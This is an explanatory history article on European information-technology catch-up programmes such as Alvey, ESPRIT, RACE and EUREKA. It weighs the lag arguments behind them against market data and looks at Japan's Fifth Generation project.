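# European technology catch-up programmes: what the lag arguments predicted and what happened

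## What were the European catch-up programmes?

The European catch-up programmes are public research schemes, starting in 1983, through which Britain and the European Community (the forerunner of the European Union) paid firms and universities to work together on information technology. Their backers argued that Europe lagged behind the United States and Japan. A lag argument is the claim that a country or region is behind its rivals in a technology, that the gap will grow or do harm, and that a proposed policy will narrow it. A catch-up programme is public spending that rests mainly on such an argument. The main ones were Britain's Alvey Programme and, at European level, ESPRIT, RACE, EUREKA and the Framework Programmes, which continue today as Horizon Europe. Politicians now make lag arguments about artificial intelligence. Whether Europe was behind, whether the programmes helped, and whether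 being behind justified the spending are separate questions.

### The technology gap of the 1960s

Europe had been through a similar scare before. In January 1966 the science ministers of the OECD, the organisation of the industrialised market economies, asked it to study the technology gaps between its members. *High-Tech Europe* (Sandholtz, 1992) summarises the resulting reports, *Gaps in Technology*. The United States spent 3.4 percent of its national product on research and development, against 1.5 percent in the OECD's European members. IBM accounted for about three-quarters, by value, of all the computers installed in the West, and American makers together accounted for 90 percent.

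The OECD's experts blamed the lag on national markets that were too small, firms that were too small to match American research budgets, and governments that spent too little on industrial research. They advised Europeans to pool their efforts. Research grants do not directly change market size, which economists call a framework condition, part of the setting in which firms work, along with capital, skills, demand and regulation.

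The French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber made the same diagnosis in far more alarming terms in *The American Challenge*. He predicted that the United States would have entered another world by 1980, and that Europe might drop out of the advanced civilisations within a generation if it kept lagging in electronics. He thought the choice in computers was between an all-European plan and domination by IBM. Sandholtz calls some of these predictions hysterical and notes that they did not come true, but he also finds that policy-makers widely accepted the underlying diagnosis.

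European governments accepted that Europe lagged in technology but did not adopt the proposed Europe-wide remedy. Each large country instead backed a national champion, a domestic firm that the government protects or subsidises so that it can compete with foreign leaders. In 1964 the American firm General Electric bought half of Machines Bull, the main French computer maker, and the US government then refused export licences for computers that the French atomic energy commission had ordered. France responded with the *Plan calcul*, budgeted at 450 million francs for 1967 to 1970, and arranged the merger of two small firms into a new champion, CII. Britain merged its remaining computer makers into ICL in 1968, took a 10.5 percent stake, and gave the company 94 percent of central-government computer orders in its first year. Germany already had Siemens as a champion, though the country's most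 successful computer firm, Nixdorf, shunned government aid. The one attempt at a joint European computer venture, Unidata, collapsed in 1975 when the French government steered CII into a merger with Honeywell-Bull.

European governments had known about the gap for some fifteen years before they agreed to act on it together, so weakness alone did not produce cooperation. Sandholtz argues that they cooperated only after their national champions had disappointed them.

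### The programmes

Britain's Alvey Programme grew out of a trip to Tokyo in October 1981, when the Department of Industry sent a delegation to look for joint ventures with Japanese firms. The delegates instead heard about the Fifth Generation project, Japan's state-led plan to build parallel computers that reason by logic. They came home "deeply shaken", as one of them told Ringrose (1994), whose doctoral thesis, *The Bureaucratic Imperative*, draws on some eighty interviews. A committee under John Alvey, the technology director of British Telecom, then drew up a five-year programme. Alvey had about £100 million in mind, and the department's officials suggested tripling that. The final total was £350 million: £90 million from the Department of Industry, £60 million from the Ministry of Defence, £50 million from the research council for science and engineering, and £150 million from the participating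 firms. That is roughly £940 million in 2018 prices, according to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), an essay by one of the programme's evaluators. Work began in 1983 on advanced chips, software engineering, human-machine interfaces, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", the official British term for much of the artificial intelligence of the time.

ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology, was the Community's counterpart. In late 1981 Étienne Davignon, the Community's commissioner for industry, invited the heads of the twelve largest European electronics and computer firms to a round table. The Twelve, as these firms became known, included ICL, Bull and others that their own governments had long supported. Davignon offered to find the money if they wanted to cooperate and could say on what, and the firms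 wrote the plan. A pilot phase ran from 1983 with 11.5 million ECU from the Community (the ECU was its unit of account, which the euro later replaced one for one), and about 70 percent of the pilot money went to the Twelve. On 28 February 1984 the Council, where the member governments vote, approved a five-year first phase of 1,500 million ECU. According to CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*, preserved in the Commission's archive, the programme was meant to give European industry the basic technologies it needed to compete in the 1990s, promote cooperation between firms, and prepare the way for common standards. The research covered microelectronics, software, advanced information processing, office systems and computer-integrated manufacturing. The money lasted three years instead of five, and a second phase of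 about 3,200 million ECU followed.

RACE took the same approach to telecommunications. Technologists from the same twelve firms planned it, and it aimed to produce a common design and common standards for Europe's next telephone and data network. The national telephone monopolies wanted their own association to do that work, and a compromise split it between RACE and the association. The Council approved a definition phase in July 1985 and the main phase in autumn 1987. The Community committed 550 million ECU to the main phase, which the participants were to match.

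EUREKA was a French initiative outside the Community's institutions. President François Mitterrand proposed it in April 1985, soon after the United States launched its Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence research programme. French officials feared that the American programme would subsidise commercial rivals, draw away European scientists and restrict access to its results on security grounds. Seventeen governments agreed to EUREKA within three months. It has a small secretariat and awards no grants. Consortia from at least two countries obtain the EUREKA label for a project, then ask their own governments for support. By 1990 the announced projects totalled almost 6,000 million ECU, about 30 percent of them in computing, chips and communications.

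The Framework Programmes are the multi-year research budgets of the Community and later the EU. Before them, the Council approved research programmes one at a time, more than 25 in a decade, with little overall planning, according to *EU framework programmes for research and innovation* (Reillon, 2017), a history for the European Parliament. Davignon wanted a single framework, and the Council adopted the first for 1984 to 1987 with an indicative budget of 3,750 million ECU. It included ESPRIT, whose first phase received 750 million ECU from the Community, a fifth of the total. Later programmes were larger and covered much more than industrial research. The seventh had €55.8 billion for 2007 to 2013, according to an Irish parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2018). Horizon 2020 had €74.8 billion after a cut from €77 billion, according to the European Parliament's *Policy for research and technological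 development*, and the current programme has €95.5 billion, according to EUbusiness' *Horizon Europe* (2026).

The totals for Alvey and for ESPRIT's two main phases include the participants' own money. The Community paid 750 million of the 1,500 million ECU for ESPRIT's first phase. EUREKA's total is the value of the projects its members announced. The totals for RACE and the Framework Programmes include only public money.

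| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Davignon proposes a Community strategy for information technology to the Council |
| 1981 | British mission to Tokyo (October); Davignon convenes the Twelve |
| 1983 | Alvey and the ESPRIT pilot phase begin; Council adopts the first Framework Programme (July) |
| 1984 | Council approves ESPRIT's first phase (28 February) |
| 1985 | EUREKA founded; RACE definition phase approved |
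| 1986 | Single European Act gives Community research a firm legal basis |
| 1987 | Second Framework Programme; RACE main phase |
| 1988 | Council formally adopts ESPRIT's second phase (April); Alvey's five years end |
| 1990–1998 | Third, fourth and fifth Framework Programmes adopted (1990, 1994, 1998) |
| 2002, 2006 | Sixth and seventh Framework Programmes adopted |
| 2014–2020 | Horizon 2020 |
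| 2021–2027 | Horizon Europe |
| 2026 | EU institutions negotiate the 2028–2034 programme |

The Commission has suggested €175 billion for 2028 to 2034, and in November 2026 the Parliament's research committee asked for €200 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026).

### Why "precompetitive", and why half the cost

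Alvey and ESPRIT both paid for precompetitive research, which is far enough from a product that rival firms will share it. It falls between basic science, where nobody has a product in mind, and the development of goods for sale. ESPRIT's legislation placed it five to ten years from commercial use. In practice the boundary was loose, and the Commission meant it to be. One Commission official gave Sandholtz the working definition "Anything two companies are willing to do together." Veronesi (1983), the member of the European Parliament who reported on the proposal, complained in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on Energy, Research* that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely.

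Legal limits were a large part of the reason for choosing long-term research. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, gave it no general power over research and no mandate for industrial policy, and the other founding treaties covered coal, steel and nuclear energy. Long-term research avoided the constitutional trouble that would have come from appearing to promote particular firms in the market. The Commission used Article 235 of the Treaty of Rome as its legal basis. This clause let the Council act where the treaty provided no powers, but all ten member states had to agree. Germany and Britain held ESPRIT up over the winter of 1983–84, though neither objected to its content, until the Commission promised to fund it within existing budgets. The Single European Act solved this problem by adding research to the treaty, and the Council of the European Communities'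 *Council Decision of 11 April 1988 concerning the European strategic programme* (1988) cites one of the new articles as the basis for ESPRIT's second phase.

Competition law also favoured research far from the market, because Community antitrust rules restrict agreements between rivals and joint research by an industry's largest firms was easier to defend at that stage. In late 1984 the Commission went further and adopted Regulation 418/85, which exempted many joint research agreements, including joint exploitation of the results. The exemption had a time limit where partners in joint production and marketing together held more than 20 percent of the Community market.

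The British government's reasons for funding precompetitive research were as much political as legal. Margaret Thatcher's ministers disliked subsidies to industry, and Ringrose adds that world trade rules and Community competition rules prohibited direct subsidies. That prohibition cannot have been very strict, since France, also a Community member, was paying large sums to its computer champion in the late 1970s. According to Ringrose's interviews, ministers could accept public money for basic research, but a programme of basic research alone would have gone to the education department. Officials at the industry department wanted to keep the budget, so they proposed an "ingenious solution", as one of them described it to her, of funding precompetitive research *in firms* on condition that the firms collaborated and paid half.

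In shared-cost funding, the public body pays part of a project's cost, usually half, and the participants pay the rest. Under Alvey, universities got their full costs and firms normally got 50 percent. ESPRIT also paid firms half, and could pay universities and small companies more. The Commission reasoned that a firm spending its own money would stay committed and choose research relevant to its markets. Cost sharing also complicates any later judgement of the programmes, because a firm willing to put up half the cost may have meant to do the work anyway. Evaluators call what happened only because of a grant its additionality. To measure it, they need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the policy.

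### From call to contract

ESPRIT required each project to have at least two independent industrial partners from two member states. In 1985, a British software house that wanted money for a project costing 4 million ECU might have teamed up with an Italian machine-tool maker and added a Belgian university. The project also had to fit the work programme, a yearly statement of the research that the Commission wanted. Several hundred technical experts wrote the details, but the large firms had an early say through a steering committee, and Ringrose found that projects designed by that committee always ended up in the work programme.

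The Commission then published a call for proposals in the Community's *Official Journal*. The May 1985 call drew 389 proposals, of which 95, about one in four, won funding.

Experts from industry, universities and laboratories read the technical part of the proposal in Brussels without knowing who had sent it. The consortium had to set out its objectives, the resources it needed, what it would deliver and milestones that others could use to check its progress. A proposal failed at this stage only if a majority of the panel voted against it. The panel sent a shortlist, with its reasons, to a committee led by a Commission official. The committee then learned the partners' names and judged whether they could do the work and sell something based on it. The head of the Commission's task force for information technology made the final choice with his division heads.

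A management committee with two representatives from each member state then had to approve the selection. Any project of 5 million ECU or more also needed the committee's specific approval by qualified majority, a weighted vote. The 4 million ECU project would have passed as part of the general package. The committee rarely rejected anything.

The Commission then signed a contract with each partner and paid 30 percent of its contribution at once. The partners were jointly and individually liable, and owned the results in equal shares. Other ESPRIT participants had privileged access to those results if they needed them for their own projects. A project manager at the Commission reported on progress every month, outside experts reviewed the work every six months, and further payments depended on the reviews.

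Accounts differ on how much politics affected the selection of projects. Member states cared about *juste retour*, the idea that a country should get back in grants about what it pays in. Sandholtz reports that there was no formula for it, that a member of the management committee did not think it a problem, and that survey participants did not complain of political meddling, though all of them had won contracts. Former members of the expert panels told Ringrose that Commission officials stressed national balance as a criterion. Others told her that when a well-connected firm's proposal failed, the firm could get its government to suggest that the wrong panel had read it, and the Commission might then send it to a more sympathetic one. Ringrose's sources were closer to the decisions, so their account is probably more accurate for borderline proposals.

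## What did the lag arguments claim, and was Europe behind at the time?

A lag argument has five steps: a measured gap, a forecast that the gap will widen, a rival's programme that will widen it faster, a remedy, and the harm that will follow if nobody adopts the remedy. A reader can accept some of these steps and reject others. The Commission's proposal for the first phase of ESPRIT, sent to the Council on 2 June 1983, had all five.

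As evidence that Europe was behind, the Commission cited the Twelve, who had written to Davignon about their weak market position, and added that the Community was importing more and more of its technology. It expected the gap to widen because the United States and Japan had started large research programmes. It also expected information technology to drive economic growth for at least the rest of the century, so it argued that Europe would lose exports and jobs if its industry was weak. It proposed joint precompetitive research because it considered national programmes too small and found that they duplicated one another.

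National governments made the same case at home. President Mitterrand warned in September 1983 that without a common effort the Americans and Japanese would leave Europe "submerged". Heinz Riesenhuber, the German research minister, defended a programme of 3 billion marks in 1984 by saying that Germany's share of the world high-technology market was stagnating while Japan's had doubled in a decade.

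### The rival programmes and the remedy

Backers of the European programmes could cite American and Japanese ones, whose budgets Sandholtz lists. In 1980 the Pentagon began an eight-year, $680 million programme for very fast military chips. In October 1983 it announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, with $600 million over five years for advanced computing and artificial intelligence. Planners first estimated that the Strategic Defense Initiative would cost $26 billion. Japan had smaller civilian programmes in optical components ($77.5 million), new kinds of chip ($100 million) and supercomputers ($92.3 million), in addition to the Fifth Generation project.

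A rival's budget shows how much effort it is making but is weak evidence of results. Americans themselves disagreed about whether the Pentagon's money would help their firms in commercial markets or distract them, since makers of office computers do not need chips that survive radiation. In telecommunications the feared rival was AT&T, the American telephone giant. A 1982 settlement with the US government freed it to sell equipment abroad, and it moved into Europe at once through deals with Philips and Olivetti. But by the early 1990s the Netherlands was the only European country that had ordered AT&T's main digital exchange.

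The best evidence for the European fears was an earlier Japanese project. In 1976 the Japanese government and the country's five largest computer and chip companies began joint research on very large-scale integration, the packing of tens of thousands of components onto one chip, with about $121 million from the government. Japanese firms' share of the world market rose from 12 percent for 4K memory chips in the mid-1970s to 70 percent for 64K chips in 1981. Sandholtz credits the project with breakthroughs, but he also describes how Japan limited chip imports and kept out almost every foreign investor except IBM and Texas Instruments. The project therefore does not fully explain the gains, and a European copy of it would have lacked the closed home market.

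In July 1980 Davignon told industry executives that Japan had caught up with the United States in chips in only four years, with less public spending than European governments' combined total. If he was right, a shortage of public money had not caused the European lag, which made a request for more money harder to justify. The Commission argued that Europe spent its money badly because each government paid separately for the same research. Pooling research would deal with that duplication. It would do much less about the small, separate national markets that the OECD had blamed in the 1960s, although the Commission hoped joint work would lead to common standards.

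ESPRIT was also small relative to the industry it was meant to rescue. Community firms spent about $5 billion a year on information technology research, while some American companies spent $2 billion each. The Commission estimated that ESPRIT would amount to 6 percent of the Community's total research in the field. It argued that this was enough, because Europe's rivals devoted only 5 to 10 percent of their research to precompetitive work and ESPRIT would bring Europe up to the same level. This is a reasonable argument about the balance of research, but it does not explain how a shift of this size would win back markets.

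### The forecasts and targets

Between 1980 and 1986, the backers and some outside observers put numbers or dates on their claims. The table lists those that could later be checked, at least in principle.

| Date | Who | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| July 1980 | Davignon | Europe's share of semiconductor production to rise from 6 to 12 percent by 1985 |
| 1982 | French research law | National research spending to rise from 2.01 percent of national product (1981) to 2.5 percent by 1985 |
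| 1982 | French electronics plan, for 1983–87 | Output growth of 9 percent, against a trend of 3; 50,000 new jobs, against 10,000 lost; a trade surplus of 14,000 million francs, against a deficit of 20,000 million |
| 1982 | French electronics plan | Independence in chip technology by 1986 |
| By 1983 | The Twelve | Most of the industry could disappear within a few years unless Europe mounts a large joint programme |
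| 1983 or 1984 | *The Economist* | Europe's trade deficit in information technology to grow from about $9 billion (1983) to $26 billion (1994) |
| 1986 | The Commission | Europe's share of the world market to fall from 23 percent (1980) to 21 percent (1990) |

Davignon's target should be judged by the production of integrated circuits, the chips that combine many components, in Europe. His starting figure of 6 percent fits Western Europe's share of world production of these chips, which was 5.8 percent in 1980. European firms' share of the whole semiconductor market was about 12 percent in 1983 and falling. Anyone who confused the two measures could have announced that Europe had reached the target two years early.

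The Twelve's warning is much harder to check. They wrote to Davignon that without a joint programme of sufficient size "most if not all of the current IT industry could disappear". The Council then approved the programme, so if the firms survived, either ESPRIT could have saved them or they might never have been in such danger. Settling the matter would require evidence of what would have happened without the programme, and the letter gave none.

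The trade forecast that Ringrose cites has the deficit nearly tripling from $9 billion to $26 billion in eleven years, which is growth of about 10 percent a year. Ringrose adds that Europe still had a surplus in information technology goods and services in 1975, and gives a growth rate of 15.5 percent a year for European information technology between 1984 and 1988. A deficit that grows more slowly than the market shrinks relative to it, so the forecast of a larger dollar deficit is compatible with a steady or even a stronger industry.

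The Commission's 1986 forecast was milder still, a loss of two points in ten years. Such a slow decline does not fit well with the Twelve's talk of disappearance.

Only France published two sets of figures, one for its plan and one for existing trends. This made its plan the most honest forecast of the group, because readers could see what difference the money was supposed to make. The trend figures were still only extrapolations. The government had also promised that 140,000 million francs would go into electronics over five years, 60,000 million of it from the state, and Sandholtz thinks it almost certainly broke that promise. If the industry missed its targets, nobody could say whether the plan was wrong or the money had not arrived. By 1984 the directorate running the plan admitted that France could not afford the effort on its own, and the government had become one of the strongest supporters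 of ESPRIT.

### The firms behind the diagnosis

The Twelve were Bull, Thomson and CGE from France; Siemens, Nixdorf and AEG from Germany; GEC, ICL and Plessey from Britain; Olivetti and STET from Italy; and Philips from the Netherlands. The firms that said Europe was behind also designed the remedy and received most of the pilot money. Van Walsum-Stachowicz (1994), in *Corporate Diplomacy and European Community Information Technology Policies*, asked officials, executives and outside observers about the firms' role and concluded that they had a "preponderant influence" on the design, approval and running of ESPRIT in the early and mid-1980s.

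The firms also decided what kind of remedy was offered. According to Ringrose, Davignon first suggested that they manufacture together. They refused because none of them wanted to give up its own manufacturing strengths for the common good, so he turned to precompetitive research, which was further from their business. Their trouble was making and selling standard products at a profit, and research so far from the market was at best an indirect answer to it.

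The Commission relied on the companies to make the case for the programme. It had paid for a series of studies but did not publicise them, because the twelve companies would have had no credibility with their national governments if they had seemed to be repeating the Commission's arguments. A French research official told Sandholtz that "the officials listen" when a country's three largest electronics companies all call something a good idea. A German official guessed that companies there backed ESPRIT partly because the research ministry was cutting its own grants to industry at the time.

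The overlap also matters because governments heard the same story from several sources and could easily mistake this for independent confirmation. On chips, the Alvey report and the ESPRIT plan made the same diagnosis. Derek Roberts, the research director of GEC, chaired the group that planned Alvey's chip work and sat on the equivalent ESPRIT group. He told Ringrose that the quickest way to write the British paper was to take the European one and edit out whatever concerned Siemens and Thomson.

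This is a reason to check the diagnosis against figures that other people collected, but it doesn't make the diagnosis false. The Twelve knew their markets better than any official did, and firms in real trouble also ask for help.

### Three ways of measuring the gap

If IBM builds a computer in France and sells it to a German bank, the sale is American by the firm's nationality but European by place of production or use. People who spoke of "Europe's share" in the 1980s switched between these measures with little warning, though the measures give different results.

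The size of Europe's lag also depends on whether one counts countries separately or together. In 1981 Britain had 4 percent of the world market for information technology, France 6 percent and West Germany 7 percent, while Japan had 19 percent and the United States 47 percent. Ringrose cites these figures, which come from a British government advisory body, as evidence of how weak British firms were. But the three European countries together had 17 percent, and the Commission put the share of Europe as a whole at 23 percent in 1980. Europe's share was therefore roughly the same as Japan's and far below that of the United States.

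### Chips

The case for a serious lag was strongest in chips. European firms held about 16 percent of the world semiconductor market in 1978 and about 12 percent in 1983, according to Sandholtz. A longer series from van Walsum-Stachowicz falls from about 17 percent in 1964 to 10 percent in 1980. The two series do not match around 1980, probably because they count different things, but both decline. Philips was the only European chip maker in the world's top ten, and it slipped from fourth place in 1979 to sixth in 1983.

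The firms were also doing badly as businesses. By the mid-1970s no European company made standard integrated circuits, the mass-produced memory chips and processors on which computers run. The Europeans made custom chips, largely for their own products. As of 1980, the chip division of Siemens had not made a profit since 1965. SGS-Ates, Italy's national champion, had never made a profit on integrated circuits. Philips had made a profit on them once, in 1979, with help from an American company it had bought.

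European firms lost ground in their home market more slowly than the rhetoric suggested. Their share of the integrated circuits sold in Europe fell from 33 percent in 1977 to 30 percent in 1981. Over the same period, the American share fell from 64 to 62 percent and the Japanese share rose from 3 to 8 percent. American firms still had twice the European share in 1981 and remained the dominant rival, as they had been in 1966.

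Western Europe's share is lower and steadier when measured by place of production. It made 6.7 percent of the world's integrated circuits in 1978, 5.8 percent in 1980 and 5.9 percent in 1982. Its output was growing by 12 percent a year, compared with 17 percent in the United States and 25 percent in Japan.

The largest gap was in the use of semiconductors. In 1984 consumption per person was $52 in the United States, $61 in Japan and $14 in Europe. Poorer countries pulled the European average down, but even West Germany, the highest in Europe, reached only $22. Demand for integrated circuits also grew more slowly in Europe, at 13 percent a year from 1978 to 1982, compared with 20 percent in the United States and 19 percent in Japan.

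Europe lagged behind the United States in using semiconductors as well as in making them. van Walsum-Stachowicz estimates that imports supplied about half of Europe's semiconductors in 1980. If European factories had replaced every imported chip, their home sales would have roughly doubled, but would still have been only about a quarter of what Americans bought per head. Europe's chip makers were small partly because they had few customers, which research grants to chip makers do not directly change.

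The two problems did feed each other. In the 1960s American chip makers sold to a booming computer industry, which wanted digital circuits. European chip makers sold largely to radio and television makers, which were content with older types, and in the early 1960s Siemens saw "no real demand for integrated circuits". By the time digital chips were widely used, American firms had years of experience and the low costs that came with it. This history supports the backers' claim that a late start in chips is hard to make up, but it also suggests that weak demand came first.

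### Computers

Measured by the nationality of firms, the European computer industry had already declined sharply before ESPRIT was conceived. van Walsum-Stachowicz puts its share of the world market at about 24 percent in 1964 and 10 percent in 1980. In Europe itself, American companies held 81 percent of the market among the 25 largest suppliers in 1983. IBM's European revenue was more than seven times that of Bull, its nearest rival, which was losing money. IBM's share rose from 38 percent in 1981 to 42 percent in 1983.

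In the years just before the programmes, however, European computer companies as a group held a low but steady position among the world's 25 largest. Sandholtz reprints a list of these companies from the trade magazine *Datamation*, which included six European companies in 1978 and seven in 1983. Their share of the list's total revenue was about 11.5 percent in 1978 and about 11.8 percent in 1983, even though the dollar had risen in between, which reduces the dollar value of European sales. These firms were small and often unprofitable, and several depended on others for their best machines (Siemens made its two largest models under licence from Fujitsu). But their record as a group does not by itself support the forecast of a widening gap.

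Japan was less of a threat in computers than in chips. Japanese companies still had less than 10 percent of the world computer market in 1984, and van Walsum-Stachowicz judges that people often overstated the danger. European managers worried that Japanese firms such as NEC and Fujitsu, which made both chips and computers, might turn a lead in chips into a lead in computers.

Counting by place of production gives a different result again. In *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development* (1985), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment compared output with purchases for the six leading countries. The figures are for 1982, in millions of dollars.

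| Country | Computers produced | Computers bought | Production as a share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33,550 | 26,888 | 125% |
| Japan | 7,179 | 6,276 | 114% |
| France | 3,834 | 4,720 | 81% |
| West Germany | 3,511 | 3,789 | 93% |
| United Kingdom | 1,929 | 2,898 | 67% |
| Italy | 1,076 | 1,343 | 80% |

The four European countries together produced computers worth $10,350 million, over 40 percent more than Japan and about 18 percent of the world total. They made about four-fifths of what they bought. The gap between that 18 percent and the 10 percent share of European firms was largely due to IBM, which had opened factories and laboratories in Europe early on. So Europe had a substantial computer industry, but Americans owned much of it. The industry employed Europeans and supplied European customers but did not give European governments control, so whether American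 ownership was a problem depended on what one wanted from it.

Computer sales in Western Europe rose from $5.8 billion in 1975 to $16.1 billion in 1982, but their share of combined sales in Europe, the United States and Japan fell from 27 percent to 23 percent.

### Telecommunications

Europe was ahead in telephone equipment on the usual measure, the trade balance. Every Community country that *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development* lists had a surplus in 1981: $681 million for West Germany, $270 million for the Netherlands, $234 million for France, $144 million for Belgium and Luxembourg together, $96 million for Britain and $42 million for Italy. Their combined surplus had grown by about 40 percent since 1977, though the British, Belgian and Italian surpluses had shrunk. French engineers had developed the first fully digital switching system in the mid-1970s.

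The backers of RACE had a fair answer to this. About 80 percent of the Community's exports of telecommunications equipment outside its own borders in 1980 went to the Third World, including the oil-exporting countries. The Community ran deficits with the United States and Japan, and these were growing by the middle of the decade. The surplus was also partly due to closed markets, which tend to produce a surplus whatever the quality of a country's own equipment. The national telephone monopolies bought mainly from domestic suppliers, so imports made up only 2 percent of the French market in 1981, 4.1 percent of the German and 10.4 percent of the British.

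Europe clearly lagged in the use of new services. In 1980 it had 47,400 fax machines, while the United States had more than 225,000. In 1982 on-line data services were worth about $200 million in Europe and $800 million in the United States. Sandholtz attributes this partly to the same monopolies, which decided what customers could attach to the line and who could offer services over it. These monopolies were a framework condition that governments could change by law, without a research programme.

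### Did the gap do harm?

The backers still had to explain why it mattered who made the chips. Guy and Arnold (1987), in *Global Trends in Microelectronic Components and Computers*, a report for the United Nations' industrial development agency, noted that governments everywhere were asking whether home production was "possible, appropriate, or necessary". They also described the fear behind the question, that the leaders would take most of the benefits and everyone else would fall behind in technology and then in wealth.

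Van Walsum-Stachowicz describes two kinds of argument for domestic chip production. The first was that it built skill. Engineers believed that making memory chips in bulk taught a company things it could apply to more advanced products, and a French official told her that nobody could use chips properly without some ability to make them. The second was that depending on foreign suppliers was risky. A few suppliers might form a cartel, as Japanese makers of memory chips more or less did in the mid-1980s. They might deliver late, or a foreign government might forbid the sale, as the US government had done to France in the 1960s. A computer maker that orders special chips from a competitor also has to reveal its plans to that competitor.

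These reasons are serious, but they are narrower than the claim that Europe's prosperity was at stake. A government worried about cartels or embargoes needs a second source of supply, but not obviously a larger share of the world market. It might get that second source by spreading its orders, holding stocks or attracting a foreign factory.

Economists had a more basic objection, drawn from the classical theory of trade. A country exports what it is relatively best at producing, imports the rest, and benefits from both, so a trade deficit in chips is no more alarming than a deficit in any other good. Paul Krugman, an American trade economist, made this argument in *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession*, a 1994 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He criticised, among others, Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, who had blamed European unemployment on a lack of competitiveness against America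 and Japan and had proposed investment in infrastructure and high technology as the cure.

Krugman argued that nations do not compete with each other as Coca-Cola competes with Pepsi. Unlike a firm, a country does not go bankrupt if it cannot sell its products. Pepsi's workers buy almost nothing from Coca-Cola, but Japanese workers are Europe's customers as well as its rivals, and when they get better at making chips, Europeans can buy better chips for less. A large economy sells most of its output to itself, so its standard of living depends on how fast its own productivity grows and hardly at all on whether a rival's grows faster. Krugman also doubted that high-technology industries were special. In American statistics, capital-heavy industries such as cigarettes and oil refining had the highest value added per worker, while electronics was about average.

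Several writers answered Krugman in the same journal that summer. Lester Thurow and Clyde Prestowitz held that some industries pay better than others, that countries do compete for them, and that an aircraft order won by one country is lost to the other. Sandholtz had already made a more substantial argument in 1992. He wrote that the classical theory assumes knowledge travels easily, whereas much technical knowledge stays with the people and firms in one place, so an early lead can last. If an industry also improves the products of many others, as he thought chips did, a country that loses it loses more than the industry's own wages and profits. His example of a state that had picked such industries and caught up was Japan. Krugman had helped to develop this line of theory in the 1980s, so he did not deny that such effects were possible, but he doubted that they were large or that governments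 could find the right industries.

The central question in the dispute is how much of the benefit of making chips stays near the factory, and the European debate had very little evidence on it. Sandholtz lists many industries that chips had transformed, from watches to banking, but calls the list "illustration, not measurement". Nearly every item on it is a benefit of using chips, which a bank gets no matter who made them. The direct financial returns from making chips were modest too. The seven main American chip companies, the industry's winners, earned 16.5 percent on their equity in 1978, compared with an average of 14.3 percent for the 500 largest industrial firms.

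Krugman's objection is therefore strongest against the figures the backers quoted most, market shares and the trade deficit, because neither measures how well Europeans live. It is weaker against the worry about dependence, and it barely applies to the gap in technology use. When firms and households are slow to adopt a productive technology, domestic productivity is lower, and that is what Krugman thought mattered.

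That gap could also push policy in the opposite direction from the one the Twelve wanted. The French electronics plan obliged French firms to buy French components where possible. Such a rule helps the national chip maker but may weaken the products of the firms that must follow it. The French computer champion CII had already faced this problem during the *Plan calcul*. It was supposed to buy from the French chip champion but bought American chips because they were better.

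## Was Japan's Fifth Generation project the threat it was taken for?

The Fifth Generation project met its main engineering target and had almost no commercial effect. The Europeans and Americans who saw it as the start of Japanese dominance in computing were wrong, though Japan was taking over the memory chip market at the time.

### What Japan announced

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began planning the project in 1979. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gave American readers an account of the reasons by Koichi Furukawa, who took part. He says Japanese computers had caught up with the best foreign ones, so the planners discussed moving from catch-up to riskier research that would contribute to world science. National pride was also a motive. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) quotes his own comment from ten years earlier that the project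 would refute the accusation that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad.

A committee held well over a hundred meetings and considered candidates including supercomputers, workstations and large databases. By the end of 1980 it had settled on machines that reason. MITI presented the plan at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981, alongside separate national projects in supercomputing and robotics, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*.

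The name came from the practice of grouping computers into generations by their parts. The first generation used vacuum tubes, the second transistors, the third integrated circuits, and the fourth chips with very large numbers of components. The fifth was to differ in how it worked. The Japanese machine would draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, with many processors working on the same question at once, whereas an ordinary computer carries out a list of instructions one after another.

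The main target was a prototype with about a thousand processors, capable of 100 million to 1,000 million logical inferences per second. The plan allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the complete prototype. In 1982 the government and private firms set up a research institute, ICOT, to do the work. Most of its staff were engineers on three-year loan from Japanese computer companies.

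### What a logic program does

In most programming languages the programmer writes down the steps that the computer must take. In logic programming the programmer writes down facts and rules, then asks a question, and the computer finds the steps. ICOT started from Prolog, a logic language that came from Europe. Here is a small Prolog program about trains:

```
direct(london, paris).
direct(paris, milan).
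direct(paris, madrid).
one_change(X, Z) :- direct(X, Y), direct(Y, Z).
```

The first three lines are facts, for example that a direct train runs from London to Paris. The last line is a rule. A traveller can get from X to Z with one change if there is a direct train from X to some station Y and another from Y to Z.

Suppose someone asks where one can get from London with one change. The computer matches the question with the rule and sets X to London. It then looks for a direct train from London, finds the first fact, and sets Y to Paris. Next it looks for direct trains from Paris and finds two, so it answers Milan and Madrid. Each successful match counts as one logical inference, and this search takes four. The same program can also work out which cities one can reach Milan from with one change, although nobody wrote instructions for that.

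The example also shows why the planners thought logic would suit parallel machines. Once the search has reached Paris, one processor can follow the Milan train while another follows the Madrid train. A program with thousands of facts offers far more such branches. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (2009), Kowalski, a founder of the field, praised the Japanese for seeing this. The hard part is getting the knowledge into the program. A programmer can copy a railway timetable, but most of what a doctor or an engineer knows does not exist in a form that can be copied.

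### How the alarm spread

The delegation that Kenneth Baker, the British minister for information technology, sent to Tokyo came home "deeply shaken". Reay Atkinson, a senior official in the Department of Industry, led the group, which included a defence official and several academics. According to Ringrose, MITI had no interest in joint ventures with British firms but was keen to bring some of the academics into its own project. The civil servants were shocked at how advanced Japanese information technology was, and they feared a brain drain. They reported that British firms would remain unattractive partners until Britain put its industry in order, and that this required a large public programme in fifth generation computing. Britain then launched the Alvey Programme.

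The delegates had confused the products that Japanese firms already made with a plan for the 1990s. The British discussion had also begun before the mission, as Laurence Clarke, the technical director of GEC-Marconi, had already urged the department to create such a programme. MITI was interested in British academics, but a country about to dominate the field would have had less need of them.

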